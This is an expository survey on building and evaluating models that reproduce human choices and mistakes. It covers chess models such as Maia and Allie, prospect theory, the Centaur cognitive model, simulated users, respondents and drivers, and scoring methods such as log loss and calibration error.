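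In the board game Go, Carlson found that adding search scores to a model of human play made no measurable difference for strong amateurs but reduced log loss by about 2% for professionals. The gain was similar in games from 2025 and from 2014–15, before professionals could learn from superhuman Go programs, so it probably reflects the players' own calculation more than moves memorized from engines. The comparison with amateurs is less certain because Carlson searched the professionals' positions more thoroughly.

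Even among elite chess players, the engine improved only some predictions. For players rated above 2800, Matilda's log loss was 34.5% lower than Maia-3's when the human played Stockfish's first choice, but 3.8% higher when they played something else. Some of those other moves were just as good, so not all were mistakes. Still, search mainly helps predict when experts will find the engine's move, and it could make a model slightly worse at reproducing their errors.

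Data on elite players also needs careful cleaning. In the sets of games by players rated above 3000, bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made 76% to 98% of the moves before Carlson removed them. If they had been left in, the study would largely have shown that one engine can predict another. Removing them left only 105 people in the test above 3000, but predictions improved for 91% of them.

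### Models of individual players

A population model mixes people with different habits. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) continued training a Maia model on the games of one person at a time. This raised accuracy on that person's moves by more than four percentage points on average and improved predictions of both good moves and blunders. The starting model mattered little, and one trained on 1900-rated players worked about as well as one trained on players at the person's own level.

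Given one player's moves from 100 games, the personal models could also identify that player from a pool of 400 in 98% of cases. They could do this from the player's mistakes alone, so some errors must be personal habits that recur often enough to distinguish one player from others at the same level. A recurring mistake is more useful for a coach to know about than a random slip.

This method needs about 5,000 games per person, and *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. The paper's own method starts from a model of similar players and, according to Carlson, needs only about 20 games. Matilda describes each person with 32 numbers, which begin to improve predictions after about 60 moves, or roughly two games. But the benefit is small, ranging from a 1.4% reduction in log loss for players rated 1000–1250 to 0.3% for those rated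 2250–2500.

Accurate models of individual people may still fail to show what happens when two of those people meet. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, trained models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, without using any games between them. Hanna then had the models play each other and compared those games with 1,609 real games between the same players. One method of personalizing the models mainly made the wins, draws and losses more realistic, while another mainly made the openings more realistic. With the second method, Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight players, and the correct assignment matched the real openings best.

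Hanna adjusted each model's human move probabilities before sampling from them, first keeping only the five most likely moves and then reducing the probability of those that Stockfish rated as bad. If a move was one pawn worse than the best option, its probability relative to that option fell by about 86%. Hanna added this correction because the underlying model had learned from players of many levels but had to represent grandmasters, and it makes the simulated games partly idealized.

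### What the data leave out

The training data and main tests for the original Maia models, Maia-2 and Maia-3 all exclude moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. Tang and colleagues explain that rushed decisions add randomness that may not reflect a player's skill.

Excluding moves made with less than 30 seconds left is reasonable for a study of how skill affects choices, but it removes some of the noisiest moves people make. In a three-minute game, 30 seconds is a sixth of a player's total time. The published accuracies are therefore little evidence of how well the models predict moves in a time scramble, and anyone simulating whole games with them can't assume they will make the errors people make at the end. The tests of Maia and Maia-3 also exclude the opening moves, which players may have memorized.

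Carlson kept the moves made in time trouble and found that the numbers describing a player's personal style reduced log loss by 0.6% when more than a minute was left, but increased it by 0.3% when less than 10 seconds was left. A player's habits at normal speed may be a poor guide to the mistakes they make in a hurry.

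## Predicting and simulating people outside chess

Choices outside chess are harder to grade, but psychologists and economists still try to predict what people will choose in experiments. Companies and engineers want simulated people to test a product, a policy or a machine on.

### How prospect theory encodes error

A cognitive model is a human model that starts from a theory of how people think. The best-known one for risky choices is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. A person who wants the highest average payout would multiply each prize by its probability and add up the results. Prospect theory keeps this recipe but distorts both numbers first. For a single possible gain, the formulas are:

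v(x) = x^α

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here v(x) is how much a prize of x feels worth, and w(p) is the weight the person gives to a probability p. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and γ at 0.61 for a typical person. With these values, doubling a prize less than doubles its felt value, and people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Losses have a separate, steeper value curve.

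Suppose a person can choose between an 80% chance of 4 points and a sure 3 points. The gamble yields 3.2 points on average, so someone who wants to maximize their average points should take it. Under prospect theory, 4 points feel worth 3.387 and the 80% chance has a weight of 0.607, so the gamble feels worth 2.06. The sure 3 points feel worth 2.63, so the theory predicts that the person will choose them.

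A modeller can turn these distorted values into probabilities with the formula for noisy rationality. The formula then predicts that 64% of people take the sure points at β = 1 and 85% at β = 3. With average payouts instead, the figures are 45% and 35%. Raising β, which makes the simulated people less noisy, therefore makes the mistake more common with the distorted values and rarer with average payouts. Prospect theory puts systematic error into the values, so β represents only the noise.

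The same two parameters also predict the opposite mistake. A 5% chance of 50 points is worth 2.5 points on average, less than a sure 3. But the 5% chance has a weight of 0.132 and the prize has a subjective value of 31.3, so the gamble has a subjective value of 4.1 and the theory predicts that people will take it.

The formula also lets a designer remove one distortion at a time. If the person in the first example weighted probabilities correctly but still valued prizes on the same curve, the gamble would be worth 2.71 and they would take it, so the mistake comes entirely from the probability weights. The curve for prizes may just be a preference for safety, which a designer might want to keep in an idealized model.

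### Learning the distortions from data

Prospect theory includes only the distortions that researchers thought of. In 2021 Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 13,000 risky choice problems to find what such theories miss. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories missed. The network learned the S-shaped value curve of prospect theory from the data alone, and its results showed that the value people place on an outcome depends on context in ways that no theory had formalized.

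Peterson's network covered one kind of choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many kinds with one language model, Centaur. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, including gambles, memory tests and slot-machine games. They wrote out each session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and pressed, and what happened next.

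Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and trained a small number of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original total. Like Maia, Centaur learned by minimizing log loss, but only its predictions of human choices counted towards the loss.

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, then on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average log loss, which is comparable only within a row.

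| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A log loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialist models. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Some of the new experiments differ less from those in Psych-101 than others do. For example, Psych-101 contained no games with three slot machines, but it did contain games with two and with more than three.

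A model like this can also help researchers improve a theory. In one experiment in Psych-101, people chose between two products that four experts had rated, knowing how reliable each expert was. Binz and colleagues gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model, which generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule had a misfit of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not, and found that people sometimes picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the misfit fell to 71.7.

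### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

In the tests in the table, Centaur could see what the person had actually done up to that point. A simulated participant sees only its own earlier choices. Suppose the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through a game, and a player chooses it for the first 55 plays and the other machine for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 plays after the first. If the model plays the game by itself, it never switches machines.

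Binz and colleagues did let Centaur act alone in some experiments. In the slot-machine game that Wang and Wilson used, it earned 54.1 points on average, close to the 52.8 that people earned, and its tendency to explore the less familiar machine was about as strong as theirs. In another game, as with people, some simulated players planned ahead, some repeated choices that had been rewarded, and some mixed the two.

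*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse result for Centaur on the same slot-machine game. People pass up the better-looking machine more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, and their choices then improve as the game goes on. Centaur did not properly reproduce either pattern. Both studies may be right, because they compared different statistics and a simulated player can earn as much as people do without choosing the way they do.

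Namazova and colleagues also ran a game in which the machines swapped payouts after 50 plays. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched machines, although it had predicted choices in this game better than Llama did. Those choices came from a simple learning model, not from people, which makes this test less convincing. The third test was a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data, where the player must work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

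There is newer evidence that simulated participants can still be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Centaur supplied 25 simulated participants for each experiment that AI agents designed. The paper reports, based on a check against ten human experiments, that theories from this simulated data can carry over to people.

### Shortcuts in the choice history

People often repeat or alternate their choices, so earlier key presses help predict the next one. Xie and Zhu (2025) found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur outperformed specialist models even when the text did not describe a task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models once the choice history was removed.

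Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in the four tasks that Centaur predicted best with an instruction to press J every time. Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialist models on all four tasks. When only the key presses remained, it beat them on two. It predicted best with the full text, so it does use some information beyond the key presses.

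Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. They gave it a misleading instruction, but this is a doubtful test of understanding, because the text after the instruction showed people pressing keys it didn't call for. A model meant to predict those people can do so better by disregarding the instruction.

Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut idea more widely. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, then tested eight of them on 27 experiments while removing information step by step. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When the researchers also replaced what participants had seen and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing. They did even worse when given only the choice history.

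So these models do depend on the content of the task. The result is weaker evidence of how well the choice history alone could be used to predict choices. A model that only lacked information could still guess, so a score below guessing means the models were confidently wrong, perhaps because they had never seen such vague text in training.

Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly matters for familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models were clearly better, but only three of the 14 models beat the best model with no training on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend the models for estimating how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and only in the kinds of experiment the models were trained on.

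In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that predicting behavior successfully does not explain it, and that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of a human mind. In their tests it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually remember about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond. An experimenter who used Centaur to plan a memory study outside the range of its training data could badly underestimate how often people forget.

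Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's creators had not replied to questions about a critical study when the article was published. Binz and many of the same colleagues published another test of Centaur in May 2026, using a much larger collection of experiments called Psych-201. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur again predicted people better than the model it started from. This is some evidence against the criticism that Centaur only works on familiar tasks, but the test measured prediction, not how Centaur behaves when it acts alone.

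### Why good assistants make poor stand-ins

Most people who simulate human behaviour use an ordinary chatbot. To make one, developers first train a base model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then post-train it to be useful, for instance by rewarding correct answers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of post-training using Psych-201, a collection of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people.

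In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but it is growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people.

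The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This explanation fits earlier studies, which found human-like biases in early language models and more rational behaviour in later ones.

Binz and colleagues found that models' top choices matched people's choices less often after post-training. Post-training therefore changes which answer is most likely, as well as making models less random. A designer can restore the randomness by raising the temperature, but this doesn't change which answer is most likely.

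A model trained on correct answers can predict people's choices well overall, because people are often right. *HumanDec* (2026) trained models to predict how people sort images into 16 categories. Training on the correct labels generally gave a lower log loss over all responses than training on people's choices. But when a person got an image wrong, the models trained on people's choices more often predicted which wrong category the person would pick. Anyone who needs a model to predict mistakes should therefore score its predictions of those mistakes separately.

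### Simulated respondents and digital twins

Researchers also use language models in place of survey respondents and players in economic games. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on such tasks and compared how widely their answers varied with how widely people's did. Six leading general-purpose models had standard deviations between 53% and 70% of the human figure, while Centaur's was 93%.

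When simulated answers vary too little, extreme answers become rare. Suppose people's answers follow a bell curve and a model has the right average but only 53% of the right standard deviation. About one person in 22 is more than two standard deviations from the average, but only about one simulated person in 6,000 is that far out. A government that tested a policy on this simulated population would find almost none of the people whom the policy suits worst.

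Claude Opus 5 had the narrowest spread of the seven models and was the best of all 20 at predicting individuals. Centaur ranked 18th at predicting individuals but second at matching whole populations. The two goals conflict because always giving the most common answer is right most often, as with guessing chess moves, but doesn't reproduce a population's variation.

A model can match the spread of human answers and still get their average wrong. Centaur's averages were 0.38 human standard deviations from the true averages, compared with 0.26 for Claude Opus 5. The 93% figure is also an average over nine tasks, so too much variety in one task could offset too little in another.

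Simulated people can also be too cooperative. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that groups of language models cooperate more and vary less than human groups. A city that used them to test a voluntary water-saving scheme would probably overestimate how many people would join.

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person. Binz and colleagues found almost no benefit from telling a language model about the person it was simulating. Giving models facts such as age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire scores changed prediction by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. This was true even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter.

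A person's other answers predict their response to a question better than demographic facts do. On BehaviorBench's 50-question personality questionnaire, the best model correctly predicted 32.4% of answers from demographic facts alone. The best score rose to 43.1% with the person's earlier answers, but reached only 49.0% with all their other answers.

Huang and colleagues also trained two general-purpose models on nearly 650,000 examples of human behaviour. The models' match with whole populations improved by 46% to 63%, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4% to 12%. For now, it seems much easier to simulate populations realistically than individuals.

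### Simulated users

An assistant that plays the user in a test has learned to write clear, complete requests and stay patient, whereas real people leave things out and rephrase as they go. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that better assistants make worse simulated users. They trained models to write as users do. In simulated conversations about coding and mathematics, the success rate of GPT-4o, a strong assistant at the time, fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when these models replaced an assistant in the user's role.

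A lower score does not by itself show that a simulation is realistic, since a simulated user who typed nonsense would also lower the score. Naous and colleagues also report that their models match human behaviour better than earlier simulators do. The comparison with real customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* supports the same conclusion.

If unrealistic users raised every assistant's score equally, a company could still use them to choose between assistants. But assistants differ in how well they cope with poor requests. Suppose 40% of real users leave out a necessary detail and simulated users never do:

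| | Success with complete requests | Success when a detail is missing | Score with simulated users | Score with real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90% | 50% | 90% | 74% |
| Assistant B | 85% | 75% | 85% | 81% |

The company would choose A, even though B would have been better for its customers. A developer who kept improving an assistant against these users would also have no reason to teach it to ask for missing details, because it would never need to.

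### Simulated drivers

Engineers test the software of self-driving cars in simulated traffic before they use it around real people. Much of the danger comes from human drivers who misjudge a gap or fail to give way, so the simulated drivers have to make these mistakes as often as real drivers do.

Crashes are hard to simulate because they are so rare that training data contains few examples. Engineers at the University of Michigan (2023) mounted sensors on light poles around a roundabout and used the recordings to build a traffic simulation called NeuralNDE. One part of it learns from the recordings how vehicles react to each other. Two other parts adjust the dangerous situations it produces until they occur about as often as in real traffic. The simulation reproduces the rates, types and severity of crashes and the statistics of near misses, along with ordinary behaviour such as speed, distance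 and giving way.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes making up for the shortage of crash data by generating many plausible near misses that never happened. The proposal includes a check that the results stay statistically realistic.

Suppose simulated drivers make each kind of error half as often as real drivers do. Crashes that require one human error then occur half as often in the simulation as on real roads. Crashes that require two independent errors, such as one driver pulling out and another failing to brake, occur a quarter as often, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table applies these ratios to invented crash rates per million miles for two self-driving systems.

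| | One-error crashes, real | Two-error crashes, real | Total, real | Total, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| System B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The simulation makes both systems look much safer than they are, and it makes A look safer than B although B is safer. Doubling the simulated totals would not fix this, because the two kinds of crash need different corrections.

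Slightly lowering a model's sampling temperature can halve the rate of a rare error. If a driver model correctly gives a dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 1% and a safe one 99%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.87 halves the probability of the dangerous one. For an error with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a temperature of 0.93 has the same effect. The designer may not notice the change in normal traffic, even though it removes half of the events that the test is for.

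Engineers sometimes make simulated drivers err more often, so that they see more crashes in fewer simulated miles. If they make every error ten times as frequent, they have to divide the number of one-error crashes by about 10 and the number of two-error crashes by about 100. This works only if they know how often real drivers make each error.

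## Testing whether a model errs as people do

Developers usually judge a model of human behavior by its accuracy, meaning how often its choice matches the person's. This score can improve when a model leaves out human variability. If people choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, a program that always predicts A is right more often than one that samples from the true probabilities (70% against 58%), but only the sampling program chooses B as often as people do. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes research on human-like chess for relying mainly on accuracy, which misses this variability.

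### Accuracy and log loss

Log loss avoids this problem. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The table compares four models of the same people.

| Model's probability for A | Accuracy of top choice | Accuracy when sampling | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 70% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% (the true figure) | 70% | 58% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 70% | 66% | 0.76 |
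| 99% | 70% | 70% | 1.39 |

If people choose each action a with probability q(a), a model's log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by:

sum over all actions of q(a) × ln(q(a)/p(a))

This excess is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score "proper" if no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities, and "strictly proper" if every other forecast does worse. Log loss is strictly proper, but top-choice accuracy is only proper because every model that ranks A first gets the same score.

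Accuracy when sampling from a model is not a proper scoring rule, because an overconfident model scores higher than one that matches the true distribution of people's choices. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes a chess model that users can steer with text, reports a figure of this kind as "expected accuracy" alongside top-move accuracy. Maximizing it would push the model towards always making the most common move.

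Log loss has a weakness too, because rare errors hardly affect it. If people make a dangerous mistake 1% of the time and a model gives it a probability of 0.5%, the model's log loss is only about 0.002 too high. By comparison, Monroe and colleagues shifted the log loss of a small Maia-3 model by about 0.03 just by changing how it represents the positions of the squares.

### The ceiling that noise sets

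When people choose A 70% of the time and nothing reveals when they will choose B, no model can be more than 70% accurate. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calls the remaining 30% the irreducible error, and proposes judging a model by how much of the achievable improvement it makes:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − irreducible error)

Completeness measures how much of the possible improvement over a naive prediction a model achieves. If guessing is wrong 50% of the time, a model is wrong 35% of the time and the irreducible error is 30%, the model achieves 15 of the possible 20 percentage points of improvement, so its completeness is 75%. Its 65% accuracy is better than it might look, because no model could exceed 70% without new information about the people or the situation.

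*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that when each situation occurs many times in the data, researchers can estimate the irreducible error with a lookup table that stores the best prediction for each one. In chess, most positions occur only once, so the best possible accuracy is uncertain. It also depends on what information the model receives, and giving Maia-3 the previous positions raised its accuracy. Monroe and colleagues leave open whether the best possible accuracy keeps rising with players' skill or falls above a rating of about 2600, as Maia-3's accuracy does.

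In psychology experiments, many people answer the same questions, so researchers can test how well people predict each other. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compares each participant's rankings with the group's average ranking. Including the participant's own rankings in the average gives an upper bound on the best score a model could get, and leaving them out gives a lower bound.

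In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning. To estimate a ceiling for the models' scores, they repeatedly split the human participants into two random halves and compared the halves' answers. They measured agreement with R², which is 1 when a straight line perfectly predicts one set of average answers from the other. On text experiments, the human ceiling was 0.93 and the best model scored 0.59.

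Poor human data could have lowered the models' scores, so Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages agreed with the original ones at an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap between Gemini and the original human data therefore seems to come from the model.

A model can match people's average answers without varying as they do. Wu and colleagues also compared the full distributions of answers. Because the models gave nearly the same answer each time, the researchers asked them to state how people's answers would be distributed. A good score on this test shows that a model can describe human variability, but not that the model will reproduce that variability when it answers as a participant.

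### Allie and the difference between moves and strength

Researchers can also test a chess model by having it play people. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues did this in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024; published at ICLR 2025) with Allie, a model they trained on 91 million blitz games from Lichess. Allie uses the moves so far, the time control and both players' ratings to predict the next move (including resignation), how many seconds a person would think about it, and who will win.

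On recorded games, Allie's top choice matched 55.7% of human moves. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70 but were usually too short. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because people play most blitz moves in under five seconds, which makes a short prediction safer. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did, and in 0.1% of those where the player did not.

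Zhang and colleagues then added a search that explores possible continuations and judges them by Allie's own predictions of who will win. In the adaptive version, the amount of search is proportional to the predicted thinking time:

number of search steps = c × predicted seconds, rounded down

The study compared a version of Allie that always made 50 steps per move with an adaptive version, in which c was set so that the average was also 50. Both versions use the same total computation, but the adaptive one uses more of it where a person would stop to think.

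Four versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. To find out whether each program was as strong as its opponents, Zhang and colleagues sorted the games into 200-point bands by the opponent's rating and calculated for each band:

skill calibration error = |program's performance rating − opponents' average rating|

The performance rating is the rating that the program's results imply. A program that scores 50% against players rated 1500 performs at 1500, so its error is 0. If it scores 75%, it performs at 1693 and its error is 193.

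| Program | Average error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, closest rating level | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top choice, set to 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

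Zhang and colleagues told the top-choice version, but not the sampling version, to play like someone rated 2500 against every opponent. Its average error of 328 therefore doesn't show how much harm comes from the top choice alone. Against opponents rated around 2500, where both versions had nearly the same rating setting, the top-choice version performed 124 points better than the sampling version, but still well below its opponents' level.

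Adaptive search cut the average calibration error from 127 with sampling alone to 49, but raised move-matching accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Fixed search also reached 55.9% accuracy, but its average calibration error was 80. Two programs can therefore match human moves equally often but differ in how closely their strength matches their opponents'.

A likely reason is that accuracy gives every move the same weight, although a single blunder can decide a game. If a program makes an extra blunder on one move in 100, its accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, but it will make at least one such blunder in 33% of 40-move games.

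Opponents often complained that Allie blundered late in the game, even though its accuracy on recorded games was highest near the end. The accuracy test left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, so it may have missed some of the blunders opponents noticed.

Matching the moves of players at one level also doesn't guarantee matching their strength. According to *ChessArena* (2025), the Maia model trained on players rated around 1100 has a rating of about 1600 on online chess platforms. The model always plays the move it predicts as most likely, which removes many of the less common mistakes that those players make. And a program can match players' strength without making their kinds of mistakes, for instance by mixing superhuman moves with absurd ones.

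### A checklist

A developer who wants a faithful model can use these tests:

| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Log loss | Probabilities that are too confident or too even |
| Error rate by difficulty | The right number of errors in the wrong situations |
| Size of errors | Errors that are too costly or too harmless |
| Consistency over repeated choices | Random errors where people's are systematic, or the reverse |
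| Variation between individuals | A population of near-copies of one person |
| Results of whole games or tasks | Human-like choices that add up to the wrong level of skill |
| Judgement by people who do not know whom they face | Oddities that the developer did not think to measure |

For error rate by difficulty, Anderson and colleagues provide a human standard in chess endings. They fitted a simple formula in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. In a position with n legal moves, b of them blunders, this gives:

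blunder rate = b / (b + c(n − b))

In the best fit, players on an online chess server were about 15 times as likely to choose a given non-blunder as a given blunder (c ≈ 15), and grandmasters were about 100 times as likely (c ≈ 100). With 20 legal moves, the online players would blunder about 6% of the time if 10 of the moves were blunders and 56% if 19 were. A program that blunders at the same rate in every position could match the players' average, but it would blunder too often in easy positions and too rarely in hard ones.

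Chess engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. To measure the size of an error, *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) converts these scores into estimated chances of winning, because the same loss in centipawns matters more in some positions than in others. Under Lichess's conversion formula, a mistake that lowers the score by three pawns in an equal position reduces the chance of winning from 50% to 25%. For a player who is nine pawns ahead, the same loss reduces it only from 96% to 90%. The developer can then compare how often people and the model make errors of each size.

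Outside chess, a simulation can reproduce a bias but get its size wrong. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated participants with published human experiments. In half of the cases where people had shown an effect, the simulation showed none or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human ones.

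To test consistency, a developer can give the model the same choice twice and compare how often it switches answers with how often people do. Suppose 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. A model that samples from these percentages has the lowest possible log loss for a person it has no information about, but unlike any of these people, it gives two different answers 42% of the time.

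Language models' answers often vary too little. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model gave almost identical answers to repeated questions about the meaning of sentences, even at a temperature of 1. Sampling adds little variety when nearly all of the probability is on one answer.

Variation between individuals needs its own test, because running one model many times is not the same as asking many people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) repeatedly gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same description of a survey respondent. Real people's answers vary in ways the description doesn't explain, and the model's answers had only 12% of that unexplained variance. The figure ranged from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for loyalty towards leaders.

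Adding randomness until the variance matched that of human answers would still not create distinct simulated people, because each answer would be a separate random draw. A developer can check whether a simulated person's answers to half the questions predict the rest as well as a real person's do. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) also recommends checking whether models reproduce known differences between groups and stages of development.

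A model of one person should predict that person better than a general model does, but it can do worse when there is too little data. Carlson reports that when researchers adapted Maia to individual players with about 1,000 games each, the unadapted Maia was often better.

Human judges can notice problems that none of these measurements cover, but they should not know whether they are facing a person or a program. In a survey after play, 28.9% of respondents strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia. But all of the players knew they were facing a program, so Zhang and colleagues recommend a blind test.

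Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, ran such a test with 24 players and earlier programs. Each person played two games against each of four opponents and judged after each game whether the opponent was human. Out of 48 games against each opponent, they judged the opponent to be human in 34 against a real person, 33 against Maia, 18 against a weakened Stockfish and 12 against Stockfish at full strength. While thinking aloud, the players used words such as "strange" and "weird" most often against the weakened Stockfish.

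The comparison between Maia and the human is the fairest, because participants won most of their games against both. Both versions of Stockfish were stronger than the average participant, so some people may have judged them by strength. The study also had only one human opponent. Eisma and colleagues made every opponent take 10 seconds per move, so the test could not detect a program that takes an unnatural amount of time to move.

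Judges can also have mistaken ideas about how people behave. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once, then decide which was the person. The judges chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time. A developer who pushed that score higher would be fitting the model to the judges' expectations, which may differ from how people behave.

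## Removing error by voting and averaging

A model trained only to copy people can make better decisions than any of them. If people's mistakes are scattered, the most common choice can be right even when most people are wrong.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a chess position, 30% make one mistake and 30% make another. A model that samples moves in these proportions finds the best move 40% of the time, but if it always picks the most common move, it is right every time. In a second position, 40% again find the best move, but 50% share one mistake and 10% make another, so always picking the most common move is wrong every time.

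| Temperature | Best move found, scattered mistakes | Best move found, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Top choice | 100% | 0% |

Averaging numbers carries a milder version of this risk, because it leaves a shared error at its original size, while voting can make a common mistake certain. Suppose 36 people estimate a length. They all tend to guess 3 cm too high, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 cm. One person's typical error is √(3² + 6²), or 6.7 cm. The typical error of the group's average is √(3² + 6²/36), or 3.2 cm, and adding more people can't bring it below 3 cm.

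### When a copy can beat its sources

*Transcendence* names this effect and defines it exactly. A model transcends its sources if it earns a higher average reward than the best person in the data. In chess, the reward could be the chance of winning after each move.

The paper first proves that sampling alone can't achieve this. A model that has learned the data perfectly behaves as if it picked one of the players at random for each move and copied that player, so its average reward is the average of theirs. If three players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the model finds it 40% of the time, which is worse than the best of them.

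The second result is that sampling at a low enough temperature achieves transcendence exactly when always taking the top choice gets a higher reward than the best player does. Sampling at a very low temperature almost always picks the top choice, so it gets almost the same reward.

The third result shows that voting can remove error even when all the votes come from one person. Suppose a player with 20 legal moves picks one at random 90% of the time and otherwise plays the best move. The best move then has a probability of 14.5% and every other move 4.5%, so an accurate model of this player would play perfectly if it always chose the most likely move. This works only if the player's errors are random rather than systematic.

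The theory in *Transcendence* applies temperature T by making each option's new probability proportional to exp(p/T), where p is the old probability, instead of the usual p^(1/T). For options at 50%, 30% and 20%, its formula gives 39%, 32% and 29% at T = 1, while the usual formula leaves them unchanged. The two formulas agree only as T approaches zero, when both give the top choice. The second and third results depend only on that limit, so they also hold for the usual formula.

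### The ChessFormer experiments

To test the theory, the researchers trained three versions of ChessFormer, which is unrelated to the 2026 Chessformer architecture behind Maia-3. ChessFormer takes the moves of a game as a string of characters and predicts what comes next, without being given the board or the rules. Each version was trained on Lichess games between players rated up to a different limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then measured each version's strength in 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

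At a temperature of 0.001, the versions trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The version trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players in its training data.

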